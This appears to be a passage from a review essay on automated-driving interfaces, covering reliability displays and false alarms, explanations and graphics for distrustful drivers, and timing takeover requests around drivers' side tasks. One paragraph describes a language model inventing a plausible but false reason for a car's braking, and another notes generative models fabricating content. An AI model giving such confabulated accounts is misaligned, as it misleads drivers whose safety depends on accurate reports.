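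Scent is hard to use in practice because it takes time to reach the driver and longer to clear. If the car's reliability changed twice within a minute, the two scents would mix. People also stop noticing a smell after a while, and an open window or a head cold can keep them from smelling it at all. Passengers have to put up with the scent, and someone has to refill the dispenser. Scent would suit a slow change, such as a fog bank that will last ten minutes, better than a sudden event such as a lane departure.

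### One flag in 106

In both of Kunze's experiments, the display followed the visibility exactly and showed its highest level when the car failed. A real display has to estimate the risk, and because failures are rare, most of its signals will be false alarms, as with the collision warning in the earlier example.

Suppose that a car gets into a situation it can't handle in one minute of driving out of every 5,000. Its display flags 95% of those minutes, but also 2% of ordinary ones. Over 500,000 minutes, the flags look like this:

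| | Car fails | Car copes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Display flags the minute | 95 | 9,998 | 10,093 |
| Display does not flag it | 5 | 489,902 | 489,907 |
| Total | 100 | 499,900 | 500,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,093 flags are right, or about one in 106. A driver who uses the automation for an hour a day would see roughly one flag a day and a correct one about every three months. Half of the flags would be right only if the display flagged about 0.02% of ordinary minutes, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

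Such a display can still help. A failure is about 900 times as likely in a flagged minute as in an unflagged one, and the flags cover only 2% of the driving time. A driver who looked up at every flag, and at no other time, would miss 5 of the 100 failures, while one who had no display and watched the road a random half of the time would miss about 50.

But the first driver has to keep looking up despite a hundred false alarms. People usually respond less after many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the driver eventually responds to only half of the flags and still looks up at no other time, they miss 52 or 53 failures, slightly more than the person with no display.

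The false alarms may lead the driver to conclude, reasonably, that the display is unreliable. Or the driver may conclude that the car is more capable than the display indicates, because it has come through a hundred supposedly difficult minutes unharmed. In that case, a display meant to prevent overtrust would increase it.

A display with several levels avoids part of the problem, because a heartbeat of 110 is not a false alarm if nothing happens, just as a 30% chance of rain is not a wrong forecast if the day stays dry. But people learn what a 30% chance of rain means by seeing many forecasts. At an hour a day, this driver encounters only four or five failures a year, far too few to learn from experience whether 110 is more dangerous than 80.

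Designers can also set a stricter threshold, but then the display misses more failures. If it flagged only 0.2% of ordinary minutes and 70% of failures, one flag in 15 would be right, and a driver who relied on it entirely would miss 30 failures instead of 5. The stricter setting would suit a driver who watches the road anyway and wants few interruptions, but it would be much more dangerous for one who looks up only when the display flags a problem.

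### Errors the car does not detect

All of these figures are based on the assumption that something in the car detects nearly every failure. Like a takeover request, a reliability display can't signal an error that the car has not detected. In the Williston crash, according to Wintersberger and Riener, the system mistook the white side of the lorry's trailer for an overhead sign. If the software made that mistake with high confidence, a reliability display would have shown the system as reliable.

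Suppose half of the failures are silent in this way, so the display flags them no more often than it flags ordinary minutes. It then flags 2% of the silent failures and 95% of the rest, or about 48 of the 100. A driver who looks up only at flags misses the other 52, even if they respond to every flag. They would do about as well by ignoring the display and watching the road half of the time.

One way round this is to base the display on conditions rather than on the software's confidence. A car can detect that it is in roadworks, where cars like it often misread the lane lines, even if it can't detect that it has misread them. Wintersberger and Riener had this in mind when they listed accident statistics, maps and weather among the sources for trustworthiness, and Kunze's displays also worked this way, since they responded to visibility. Such a display would help Anna at the roadworks, but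 not with a strip of tyre on a clear, dry road, because nothing about the place or the weather is unusual.

The other way is to show the driver what the car has detected and let them notice what is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this on 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Graphics on the road scene showed one group boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second group its planned path, and a third group both. A fourth group had no graphics. Each driver was meant to face six hazards that the car would fail to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, with no takeover request. The only clue from the car was a missing box or a planned path that ran straight through the hazard.

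Drivers did not take over in about one in seven events. The type of graphics had no significant direct effect on whether they took over, but darkness and hidden hazards made takeovers much less likely to succeed. On a scale up to 7, drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than those without graphics, and drivers who gave higher ratings took over successfully more often. Wang and colleagues infer that the graphics help indirectly, by improving awareness.

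The evidence for that chain is weak. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had gone, so a failed takeover could have lowered the rating, rather than low awareness causing the failure. The lack of a direct effect also proves little, because each type of graphics had only 12 drivers and the researchers put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at 43%. Their counts add up to 218 events, but 48 drivers with six events each would make 288. They cite an earlier study in which showing the planned path did improve takeovers in silent failures.

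The trust ratings are more worrying, because drivers gave them just after events in which the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car about 16 points more than those who saw no graphics, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it about 21 points more, on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91. Drivers may have trusted the car more because it showed its planned path, even though that path led into a pedestrian.

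A driver has to look at a pedestrian to notice that the box is missing, so graphics like these may help people who are already supervising the car but do little for someone reading a message. Wang's drivers had also practised with a silent failure and then met several more in a single session, which gave them good reason to look for missing boxes. An owner might see thousands of correctly drawn boxes before one was missing.

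## What helps a driver who distrusts a car that drives well?

Drivers tend to trust a car more when it explains its actions beforehand or shows what it has detected. But researchers have mostly tested these messages and displays on cars that made no mistakes. Their results show that drivers' trust increased, but seldom show whether it better matched how well the car could drive.

### Who distrusts automated cars, and why

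Many Americans distrust driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, a September 2025 survey of 1,164 adults, 64% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in one. The share was higher among women (70%) than men (59%), and it rose with age, from 54% of people under 30 to 73% of those 65 or over. It varied little with income, but people in households earning under $50,000 were more likely to say "very unsafe" than those earning over $100,000 (39% against 27%).

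YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found that Britons were the most uneasy of the eight nationalities, with 73% uncomfortable about driverless cars. A year earlier, YouGov had found that 85% of Britons would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. By contrast, Chinese consumers are among the world's most confident about the safety of daily travel, according to China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026), which warned that public expectations may not match what the technology can do.

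When YouGov asked Americans about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 65% chose technical malfunctions and 59% chose difficulty with unexpected situations. But 60% chose job losses, also Britons' greatest fear, as Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Someone who avoids robotaxis for the sake of taxi drivers may already have an accurate view of how the cars drive, and a display of what the sensors have detected won't change that person's mind.

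People also compare the car's driving with their own. In the American survey, 76% thought a car they drove themselves would be safer than a driverless one. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reported that 73% of British drivers would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. Overconfidence in their own driving explains little of this preference, because 70% of the Americans also preferred a car driven by an average person.

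People who have ridden in a self-driving car tend to distrust the technology much less. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, analysed a survey of 8,567 American adults from early 2026. Only 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. Of those, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of the rest. This gap does not show how much a free ride would reduce distrust, because the same figures would arise if riding changed nobody's mind and comfortable people were eight times as likely as others to take a ride. The true effect of riding probably lies between nothing and the full gap. In both groups, however, about three in four people wanted to be able to take over manually.

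These surveys are weak evidence about Anna and her motorway assistant, because they covered driverless cars, and most respondents had never been in one. They also did not measure how well the cars drive, so they can't show that respondents trust the cars too little.

### The same trip with a different driver

To find out whether people react to the machine or to its driving, researchers have to keep the driving the same. Wintersberger and Riener did this with 48 people, who sat in the passenger seat of a moving simulator. Some believed an automated system was driving, and the others believed a man or a woman was. The computer drove every trip the same way, while an experimenter in the driver's seat pretended to steer. The researchers designed the trip to be unpleasant, with busy junctions, fast hairpin bends and an overtaking manoeuvre in front of an approaching lorry.

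Neither heart-rate variability, a common measure of stress, nor the passengers' ratings of their feelings differed significantly between the groups. In interviews, eight of 14 people who had ridden with the automated system said it was no different from a human driver, but five were sceptical, including one who said, "I trust in people, not in technology".

Expression-recognition software classified passengers as happy in 7.6% of images with a supposed male driver, 4.0% with a supposed female driver and 1.9% with the automated system. For men with a supposed female driver, the figure was only 1.6%. Wintersberger and Riener suggest gender bias, which would mean that passengers judged the driver by something other than the driving. But smiles are a poor measure of trust, since people also smile at each other out of politeness.

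The evidence is too weak to support Wintersberger and Riener's conclusion that an automated driver has little effect on passengers' state of mind. A comparison of two groups of about 16 people would miss a medium-sized difference about seven times in ten. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator either, which may have calmed the people who would have been most afraid on a real road. The split in the interviews is probably more useful, because an average can hide a minority who would refuse to use the car at all.

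### What distrust costs

A driver who distrusts the automation too much to switch it on loses whatever safety and comfort it would have provided. On a clear motorway, the invented car from earlier sections fails in one event in 1,000, which is about the error rate assumed for a person driving by hand. If a supervising driver misses 28% of those failures, as in the Swedish test-track experiment, the car and driver together mishandle only 0.28 events in 1,000. In roadworks, where the car fails in one event in five, they would mishandle 56 events in 1,000, so the distrustful driver is far better off driving by hand.

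Taking over when the car was right can also cause harm. Suppose a nervous driver takes over in 50 of 1,000 events on the clear motorway. If they are ten times as good as chance at spotting trouble, there is a 50% chance that the car's one failure is among those 50. On average, they prevent half a failure and make nearly 50 needless takeovers. If one needless takeover in 100 causes a problem, for example because the driver brakes sharply in front of a lorry, the takeovers cause about as many problems as they prevent. In roadworks, even 50 takeovers at random would catch ten failures.

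Needless takeovers can be hard to identify. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, put 22 people in a simulated Level 2 car that travelled at 100 km/h while other vehicles merged in front of it. The car handled every merge by braking or changing lanes. Drivers could brake whenever they felt it was necessary, and 14 did at least once. Eight braked in all five drives, and they trusted the car less than the eight who never braked.

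All of this braking happened in the most critical event, when a vehicle pulled in five metres ahead and the car braked hard. At 100 km/h, a car covers five metres in less than a fifth of a second. The drivers were responsible for safety and couldn't know that the researchers had planned no failures, so pressing the brake was a sensible precaution. An interface that persuaded them not to brake would have brought little benefit and removed a safeguard.

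### Telling the driver why

The best-known experiment on spoken explanations is by Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*. Sixty-four students drove a simulator for about half an hour. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages, while a fourth group heard nothing:

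- how the car was acting: "Car is braking"
- why it was acting: "Obstacle ahead"
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

Hearing the reason made people think better of the car. They rated it about 24 out of 40 for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, whether or not they also heard the "how" message, compared with 21 among people who weren't given the reason. Koo and colleagues treat this score as a measure of trust, though a car can seem dominant without seeming trustworthy.

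The effect on driving was different. People who heard only "Car is braking" drove over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message, "Car is braking", made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about the steering, which was still their job. "Obstacle ahead" alone led to better driving than "Car is braking" alone, but no better than silence.

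The combined message gave the safest driving, but Koo and colleagues report that it also made people the most anxious. The anxiety finding is doubtful because their published averages run in the opposite direction to the scoring they describe. The driving result also needs to be replicated, because it was the only significant one among six measures of safe driving and each group had only 16 people.

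Kim and colleagues found that drivers liked hearing both what the car had detected and what it would do next. They compared four interfaces with no interface. Each had a screen showing a bird's-eye view of the traffic and a message that the car had detected a merging vehicle. One version added what the car would do next, another added a voice, and a third added both. Drivers gave the version with both additions the highest trust ratings, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the two versions that left out the car's next move.

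Timing may explain why the fuller message pleased these drivers and unsettled the students. Kim and colleagues gave the information four seconds before the other vehicle began to merge, whereas Koo's students had about a second to take in a longer sentence while also steering. In a pilot test by Kim and colleagues, 15 of 24 people trusted the car more when the information came four seconds earlier, and one trusted it less. Researchers at the University of Michigan likewise found that explanations raise trust only if they come before the car acts, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. This limits how much explanations can help a frightened driver. The car can announce a planned lane change well in advance, but it has no time to explain first when a child runs into the road, which is when the driver most wants to know what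 is happening.

Unlike a system limited to a few fixed phrases, a language model can answer follow-up questions, and can explain a manoeuvre at length to a new owner and briefly to an experienced one. This could help because *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yekta and Schöning, 2024), a review of interface research, found that the information people want varies from person to person and changes with experience. But at a normal speaking rate, a 20-word explanation takes about eight seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 200 metres, so longer explanations are better left until the end of the trip.

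Accuracy is a more serious problem. A message such as "Obstacle ahead" can come directly from the detection that made the car brake. A language model that receives a camera image and a record of the braking may instead produce a reason that merely fits the scene. If the car brakes for a shadow, for example, the model might attribute the braking to a cyclist on the pavement, and the driver would then take a false alarm as evidence of careful driving. Researchers testing such a system would have to check its explanations against what triggered the manoeuvre, because passengers can't tell whether a convincing explanation is true.

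### Showing what the car has detected

A graphic can stay in view longer than a spoken message, which lasts only a second or two. An augmented-reality windscreen can mark the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected, or show the path it is about to take. Wintersberger, von Sawitzky and colleagues proposed marking traffic this way in 2017 to increase trust. Kim and colleagues cite two later studies, by von Sawitzky and colleagues (2019) and Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in which displaying the car's route increased trust.

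There is also some evidence from real roads. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues of people driving partly automated cars. When the display showed that the car had detected another vehicle, drivers felt reassured that it would respond and kept the automation on. A remedy for distrust should have this effect, at least if the car did then respond.

Marking everything would clutter the view, so Wintersberger, Janotta and colleagues (2021) asked people what they wanted to know. In the first of two studies, 21 people rode in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They asked for feedback about the car's status and intentions, and preferred seeing it to hearing or feeling it. In the second, 56 people watched videos filmed from inside an automated car and selected the things in the scene they wanted feedback about in order to feel safe, trust the car and understand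 its actions. Their wish for feedback correlated with how much they trusted the car.

A car could use this to show more to people who trust it less. But people ask about what worries them, which may not be what is difficult for the car. In the study of the converted Renault Twizy described earlier, users worried more than the engineers about a pedestrian crossing and less about a crossing lorry. A display that followed the users' wishes would have reassured them about the pedestrian crossing and left out the lorry.

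Visual displays also take the driver's eyes off the road. With all four of Kim and colleagues' interfaces, drivers looked at the screen on the centre console about equally often whether the event was harmless or critical. Graphics on the windscreen should reduce this problem, though they can still cover part of the view or draw attention to the wrong place.

Another way to help is to let the driver feel what the car is about to do. *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024) reports three studies with 143 people on real motorways, in a car that could tilt its body forwards, backwards or sideways to signal its next move. The movements helped drivers who were supervising the car, but people doing side tasks found them distracting. Wald recommends using the movements under supervised automation and keeping feedback to a minimum when the driver may look away.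 A distrustful driver may still want more than the minimum in the first few weeks, so feedback that the driver can turn down seems better than a fixed amount.

### Higher trust or more accurate trust?

The objection to all of these remedies is that a display may make people trust the car more whether or not it deserves it, and so replace distrust with overtrust. The experiment by Wang and colleagues provides some evidence of this, since people who saw the car's planned path trusted the car more even though it kept failing.

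Too much trust matters little in a robotaxi that drives well, because its passengers have nothing to supervise. It might lead them to choose a less safe taxi, but it can't make them miss a hazard they were supposed to catch. Under supervised automation, safety depends partly on the driver's doubts. A car that handles 99.9% of events drives well by most standards, but its driver must still notice the other 0.1%.

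The invented figures below show why a study has to include failures. Each group of drivers faces 100 events that the car handles and 10 that it does not.

| | Trust when the car copes (0 to 100) | Trust when the car is failing | Needless takeovers in 100 events | Failures missed out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No display | 60 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Reassuring display | 80 | 80 | 5 | 6 |
| Informative display | 80 | 40 | 5 | 1 |

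If the researchers staged only events that the car could handle, the two displays would look equally good. If they staged both kinds of event but averaged the trust ratings, the informative display would seem to have no effect, because its ratings of 80 and 40 average 60, and the reassuring display would look better. They would have to examine the two kinds of event separately to discover that the reassuring display doubles the number of missed failures.

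To show that a display improves calibration, a study therefore needs:

- events that the car handles and events that it doesn't, in an order that drivers can't predict
- a comparison group that meets the same events without the display
- a display that makes realistic errors, including confident ones
- a record of needless takeovers and missed failures, as well as trust ratings for each kind of event.

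The experiments on messages do not meet the first requirement. Koo's car braked only for real hazards, so the experiment could not show whether "Obstacle ahead" would make drivers accept braking for no reason. Kim and colleagues varied how dangerous the merging was, but the car always handled it. Their interfaces had much the same effect on trust in every event and hardly changed how many drivers braked. One would expect these results from a display that simply reassures people, but an informative display could also have produced them, since there were no failures for it to show.

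Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they planned a failure at every hazard. They could count missed failures but not needless takeovers from a car that was handling the hazard. Kraus and colleagues included a malfunction and a comparison group in their study of advance information, but they asked about trust in the system as a whole.

Kunze's displays of uncertainty come closest to helping drivers judge the car rather than only reassuring them, because drivers' trust and attention both changed with the fog. But the displays were never wrong, and the car failed only once in each drive. A similar experiment on explanations would be fairly easy to run. The car could brake sometimes for real obstacles and sometimes for shadows, and give its reason each time. Drivers who had learned to judge the car would object to the braking for shadows, while drivers who had only been reassured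 would accept both.

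## Can an interface choose the right moment to interrupt?

If a car can predict a minute in advance that its driver will have to take over, it can often wait for a natural pause in what the driver is doing before alerting them. In small simulator studies, drivers found takeovers timed this way less stressful and handled them better. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the moment and how much from alerting drivers earlier.

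### Waiting for the end of the sentence

The idea comes from office computers. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that software acting on its own initiative should weigh the likely benefit against the disturbance to the user. A few years later Roel Vertegaal, who worked on eye tracking, helped popularise the term "attentive user interfaces". *Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (Ebel, 2024) gives an example from driving. If a call seems unimportant and the driver is under stress in complicated traffic, the car holds the call back until driving is easier.

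Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan found that people interrupted in the middle of a computer task took longer, made more errors and felt more annoyed and anxious than people who got the same interruption between tasks. Memory is the likely reason, since someone halfway through a sentence is holding the rest of it in mind and must either finish it or forget it.

A takeover differs from an office interruption because the driving that follows matters more than the damage to the interrupted task, which was Bailey and Konstan's concern. If Anna has to drop an e-mail before the roadworks, a typing error hardly matters. Only experiments on driving can show whether she drives better when the request comes after the e-mail than in the middle of it.

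### A car designed around side tasks

Wintersberger (2020), in *Automated Driving*, accepts that people want an automated car in large part because it lets them do other things, whereas many interfaces treat the side task as a nuisance. In his framework, designers plan for switching between tasks from the start, so that the driver and the car work towards the same goals. The framework supports the driver at three levels that traffic psychologists had long used to describe driving: strategic (planning the trip), tactical (choosing manoeuvres) and operational (steering and braking from moment to moment).

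Suppose Anna wants to finish a report on the way to work. At the strategic level, the car could offer her a route that takes five minutes longer but has one handover instead of four. At the tactical level, it could time that handover to happen some distance before the roadworks. At the operational level, it could lock her tablet as she takes the wheel, so that she isn't tempted to keep typing while steering.

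Wintersberger tested three interface concepts in driving simulators. He found multimodal and attentive interfaces promising against overtrust, and augmented reality promising for people who distrust the car. All three raised drivers' trust, even though two were meant to counter overtrust. Higher trust would be justified if the interface made takeovers safer, because the car and driver together could then handle more situations. But an attentive interface gives the driver no new information about where the car fails, so it makes mistaken trust less dangerous without making it less common.

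### How long can the car wait?

The method works only for what Ebel calls "scheduled" requests, where the car can tell in advance that its automation will end, for instance at a motorway exit or a known road closure. It has five steps:

1. From maps, traffic reports or messages from other vehicles, the car works out where its automation will end.
2. The driver's phone or tablet tells the car whether the driver is busy or between tasks.
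3. The car waits for a break, such as the moment after the driver sends a message.
4. It shows the takeover request on the device, along with the usual sound.
5. If no break comes in time, it makes the request anyway.

This works better the more notice the car has. Suppose breaks come at random, every 20 seconds on average, and the driver needs at least 10 seconds to take over. With *N* seconds of notice, the car can wait up to *N* − 10 seconds, and the chance of at least one break in that time is 1 − e^(−(*N* − 10)/20).

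| Notice | Time the car can wait | Chance of a break in time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 s | 5 s | 22% | 540 m |
| 30 s | 20 s | 63% | 1,080 m |
| 60 s | 50 s | 92% | 2,170 m |
| 120 s | 110 s | 99.6% | 4,330 m |

A car's own sensors cannot detect roadworks two kilometres away, so a minute's notice at motorway speed has to come from a map or from other vehicles. If the map is out of date, the car has no time to wait for a good moment to interrupt the driver.

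The chance of a break arriving in time depends as much on the side task as on the length of notice. If breaks come every two minutes on average, as they might for someone writing long e-mails, 60 seconds of notice gives only a 34% chance of one. A film may have no breaks, while a game that pauses exactly every 20 seconds would always offer one within the 50 seconds available.

More notice can also make the request come too early. A car that starts looking for a break 60 seconds ahead and takes the first one will make its request with about 42 seconds left on average. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers improve as notice grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes needlessly long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The car could instead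 start looking 40 seconds ahead, which would cut the average notice to about 24 seconds but lower the chance of finding a break to 78%.

The 10-second minimum need not be the same for every driver. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose predicting how long each driver will take to respond, then adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. They tested 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h with seven seconds' notice, using three traffic densities and three versions of a memory game. Buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort, so a driver predicted to respond in three seconds would get eight or nine seconds' notice.

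The proposal still needs to be tested, because everyone in the experiment had the same seven seconds and the researchers inferred preferences by asking how much more or less time people would have liked. Predicting how long a driver will need is also hard, since average takeover times in published experiments range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If a driver in the example above actually needs 20 seconds, a car with 30 seconds of notice can wait only 10 seconds for a break, and the chance of one occurring in that time drops from 63% to 39%.

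### What the simulator studies found

In *Let Me Finish before I Take Over*, Wintersberger, Riener and colleagues (2018) tested a system that made takeover requests at breaks in the side task and showed them directly on the phone or tablet. They studied 18 people in a driving simulator and concluded from driving data, bodily signals and questionnaires that such requests could reduce stress, improve takeovers and raise acceptance and trust.

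With 18 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, even if each person tried every version. That is a large effect for a change in timing. Two simulator studies in *Attentive User Interfaces to Improve Multitasking and Take-Over Performance in Automated Driving* (Wintersberger, Schartmüller and Riener, 2019) added some support, as attentive interfaces again improved safety and comfort. According to Ebel's summary, drivers' response times to scheduled requests also varied less.

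That last result may be the most valuable, since drivers who respond unusually slowly are the most likely to crash. It is also plausible, because some people drop the phone when a request arrives mid-sentence and others finish typing first, while at a break in the task they have nothing to finish.

Response times can make an attentive interface look better than it is, though, because they are measured only from when the request appears. Suppose one car waits 18 seconds for a break before asking its driver to take over, and the driver does so in three seconds. Another car asks at once, and its driver takes eight seconds. The first driver responds faster but is in control 13 seconds later than the second. It would be fairer to compare how well each drives through the roadworks.

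An interface can show a takeover request on the driver's device without waiting for a break in what the driver is doing. *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles* (Lapoehn, Dziennus and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 33 people in a Volkswagen Passat inside a simulator. They searched for circles on a tablet until the car approached roadworks. In every version, an alarm sounded and a request appeared on the dashboard 10 seconds before the automation reached its limit. In the second version, the request also appeared on the tablet, which locked and went silent. The third added a notice on the tablet 26 seconds before the limit, with a running count of the distance left.

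| | Dashboard only | Dashboard and tablet | Dashboard and tablet, with early notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time left when hands touched the wheel | 6.80 s | 6.92 s | 17 s |
| Time left when the driver took over | 4.49 s | 5.55 s | 10.28 s |
| Highest acceleration | 2.27 m/s² | 1.53 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² |
| Drivers who failed to take over | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 33 |

People took over about a second sooner on average when the request appeared on the tablet, although their hands reached the wheel no faster. Perhaps the sound made everyone reach for the wheel, and the locked screen then stopped them from going back to the circles. Lapoehn and colleagues left failed takeovers out of the averages. Most of the failures happened with the dashboard alone, so the averages may understate the tablet's advantage, although the difference in failures was not statistically significant.

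Kim, van Egmond and Happee nevertheless concluded in their review that requests on the side-task device do not affect takeover time. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the sound is mainly what gets the driver's attention and the second screen adds little. In that case, a one-second gain in one simulator is weak evidence that takeovers would be faster in general. The stronger reasons for using the device are to stop the side task and to reach people who are wearing headphones or have turned the music up.

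The early notice made a much larger difference. With it, drivers took over, on average, just before the alarm was due to sound, and accelerated or braked less sharply than with either of the other versions. The notice came at a fixed time, so the benefit did not depend on sensing the driver's attention. But each search for a circle was short, and drivers might have found it harder to stop in the middle of a long e-mail.

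Holländer and Pfleging's *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* compares ways of giving such early notice of planned handovers. Twenty-four people chatted, corrected an e-mail or watched a video on a phone or a central display while a simulated car drove for about 90 seconds towards a motorway exit. In one drive a shrinking bar showed the distance left, in another a countdown showed the seconds left, and a third drive had neither.

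Eighteen of the 24 preferred the bar, and some said they could follow it out of the corner of their eye. Two found the countdown stressful, and four ignored it. Ten suggested showing the takeover request on whichever device the driver was using. Holländer and Pfleging found no significant effect on reaction times or driving quality, yet they also conclude that advance notice improves driving. The scenario had no other traffic and a missed takeover had no consequences, so even a useful warning was unlikely to produce a measurable effect.

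Another option is to move the side task off the device. Schartmüller, Weigl and colleagues (2021), in *Displays for Productive Non-Driving Related Tasks*, had 53 people work in a simulated Level 3 car using either a head-up display or spoken text. While the car drove, people who listened looked around more widely but also looked at the centre of the road for longer at a time. Some drivers who had used the head-up display made potentially dangerous glances away from the road during the takeover. Workload and reaction times differed between the two conditions, but driving performance did not.

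A display near the driver's line of sight to the road therefore does not guarantee that the driver watches the road, even after the task is over. Speech leaves the eyes free, as multiple-resource theory would predict, though it suits some tasks much better than others. Anna could listen to a report but would struggle to check a spreadsheet by ear.

### Could drivers choose the moment themselves?

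If the car announced the handover early, drivers could choose their own break, and they know better than any sensor when they have finished a thought. Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024), in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, studied how drivers use this freedom in two simulator experiments with 24 drivers each. The car gave either 10 or 30 seconds of notice, and it repeated the 30-second request when 10 seconds remained.

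In the first experiment, people answered questions by text message. When they had 30 seconds of notice, they looked up at the road and then went back to the phone before taking over in about 11% of takeovers, compared with 3% when they had 10 seconds. In the second, people played a guessing game by text, asking questions to identify an animal or a fruit. Those who had already asked three or more questions when the takeover request came were more likely to finish the round before driving than those who had asked only one or two.

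So people do look for their own breaks, at least when they are close to one, but they don't necessarily use the extra time to prepare for driving. In the first experiment, people who did not switch back and forth first looked at the road an average of 7.3 seconds after the request and took over at an average of 8.0 seconds. They had apparently kept texting, then started driving after looking at the traffic for less than a second.

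This did no measurable harm to their steering or speed, but the road was straight and had only one other vehicle on it. In busy traffic, less than a second would be far too little time to work out which lane is free. Drivers who looked up earlier and then went back to the phone took 11.9 seconds to take over, which was longer, but they had seen the road after 1.4 seconds.

To deal with this, an attentive interface could ask for the driver's attention at a break in their task, lock the device, and hand over control only after the driver has looked at the road for a few seconds. To show that choosing the moment helps, researchers would need to compare this interface with a plain announcement that comes equally early. If they compared it with a sudden request 10 seconds before the limit, they couldn't separate the benefit of a well-chosen moment from that of an earlier warning.

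### Learning when to speak

The systems in these experiments followed simple rules. A learned system would instead estimate from examples how interruptible a driver is. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) reviews earlier research that relates interruptibility to the content of the side task, the person's mental state, and where their eyes and head point. It also cites evidence that data about the car's movement are not enough to identify a good moment, so such a system would need to observe the driver as well as the road.

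Interrupting at the wrong moment should do fairly little harm when the car reliably knows in advance when it must hand over control. If the system mistakes a brief pause for a real break in what the driver is doing, the driver gets the request mid-sentence, as they would in a car that doesn't time its requests. If it misses a break, the deadline triggers the request anyway. An error about the deadline is far more serious, because the car may reach a hazard such as roadworks before it has asked the driver to take over.

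Hamid and colleagues' own experiment tested messages to passengers rather than takeover requests, and used a fixed policy rather than a learned one. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode in a fully automated car in virtual reality while watching the road or using a phone. In one set of rides, a voice commented immediately on every event. In the other, it spoke immediately about an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and did not mention three other events.

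Average ratings of interruption fell from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, while overall trust barely differed (4.95 and 4.96). People found the messages less useful overall, but the drop came from events where the voice said nothing. Usefulness did not fall significantly when the voice only delayed a message.

The averages fit the theory of task breaks better than the results for individual messages do. The message about the arrival time waited for a break in a phone task, and its interruption rating fell by about 1.5 points. The message about the drop-off point was also delayed but arrived in the middle of a video, and its rating fell by about 1.8 points. People seem to have welcomed the delay even without a break, but the events differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that breaks are irrelevant.

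Passengers also disagreed about whether the car should comment on things they could see through the windscreen. Some saw no need for it, while others wanted to know that the car had noticed the pedestrian too. People who had trusted automated cars less at the start tended to rate the selective policy less favourably. The correlation between initial trust and how much more appropriate they found the policy was 0.79. An interface that speaks less may therefore suit trusting passengers but bother distrustful ones, who need reassurance most.

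Generative AI could let the car choose how to interrupt as well as when. Ebel makes five proposals, none of which he tested. In one, the car detects a traffic jam ahead and plays an AI-generated video of it on the central screen, so that the driver half-consciously prepares for it. In another, a voice assistant mentions that the exit is ten minutes away and asks whether the driver knows the route, which may prompt them to look up. The other three are requests that describe the situation and the driver's current activity, personal appeals such as a mention of a daughter's football match, and changes in sound or lighting that resemble the traffic outside.

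Ebel sees the subtlety as an advantage, because a false alarm won't annoy drivers who don't recognise it. That is a weak argument when the system is meant for safety, because those drivers also miss the sign that the car is uncertain and can't learn when to be careful. Ebel also warns that generative models invent things and are hard to test against a fixed standard. A generated video of a jam that isn't there could send the driver looking for danger in the wrong place, and a spoken takeover request that names the wrong lane could kill someone.

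### When the car should not wait

In an emergency, such as a lorry shedding its load 100 metres ahead, the car must issue the takeover request at once rather than wait for a break in the driver's other activity. An attentive interface can then help only by locking the phone and showing the warning there. Wintersberger and colleagues also proposed letting the driver respond to an emergency request on the handheld device, which saves the time needed to put it down. Ebel expects emergencies to make up a smaller share of requests as sensors improve and vehicles exchange more information, but notes that nobody knows how often they occur.

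A system that waits for the end of a message also has to detect when the driver is writing one. It doesn't need the message's contents, because the phone could send the car only a "busy" or "free" signal. Ebel's assistant would need much more, including camera images of the driver, calendar entries and possibly chat logs. People might reasonably refuse to share all that for a smoother handover, particularly if the carmaker stored the data.

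It is also uncertain how well the results apply to ordinary owners. In the experiments by Lapoehn, Holländer and Ch and their colleagues, the participants' average age was between 23 and 30. Participants also knew that a takeover would come within minutes, which most owners would not.

The level of automation is the most important limit on when an interface can wait to interrupt. Waiting for Anna to finish her e-mail makes sense only under conditional automation, which hardly any private driver can now buy. In a car that the driver must supervise, the interface should interrupt a texting driver immediately, because nobody is watching the road while it waits.

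## Does watching the driver keep drivers attentive on real roads?

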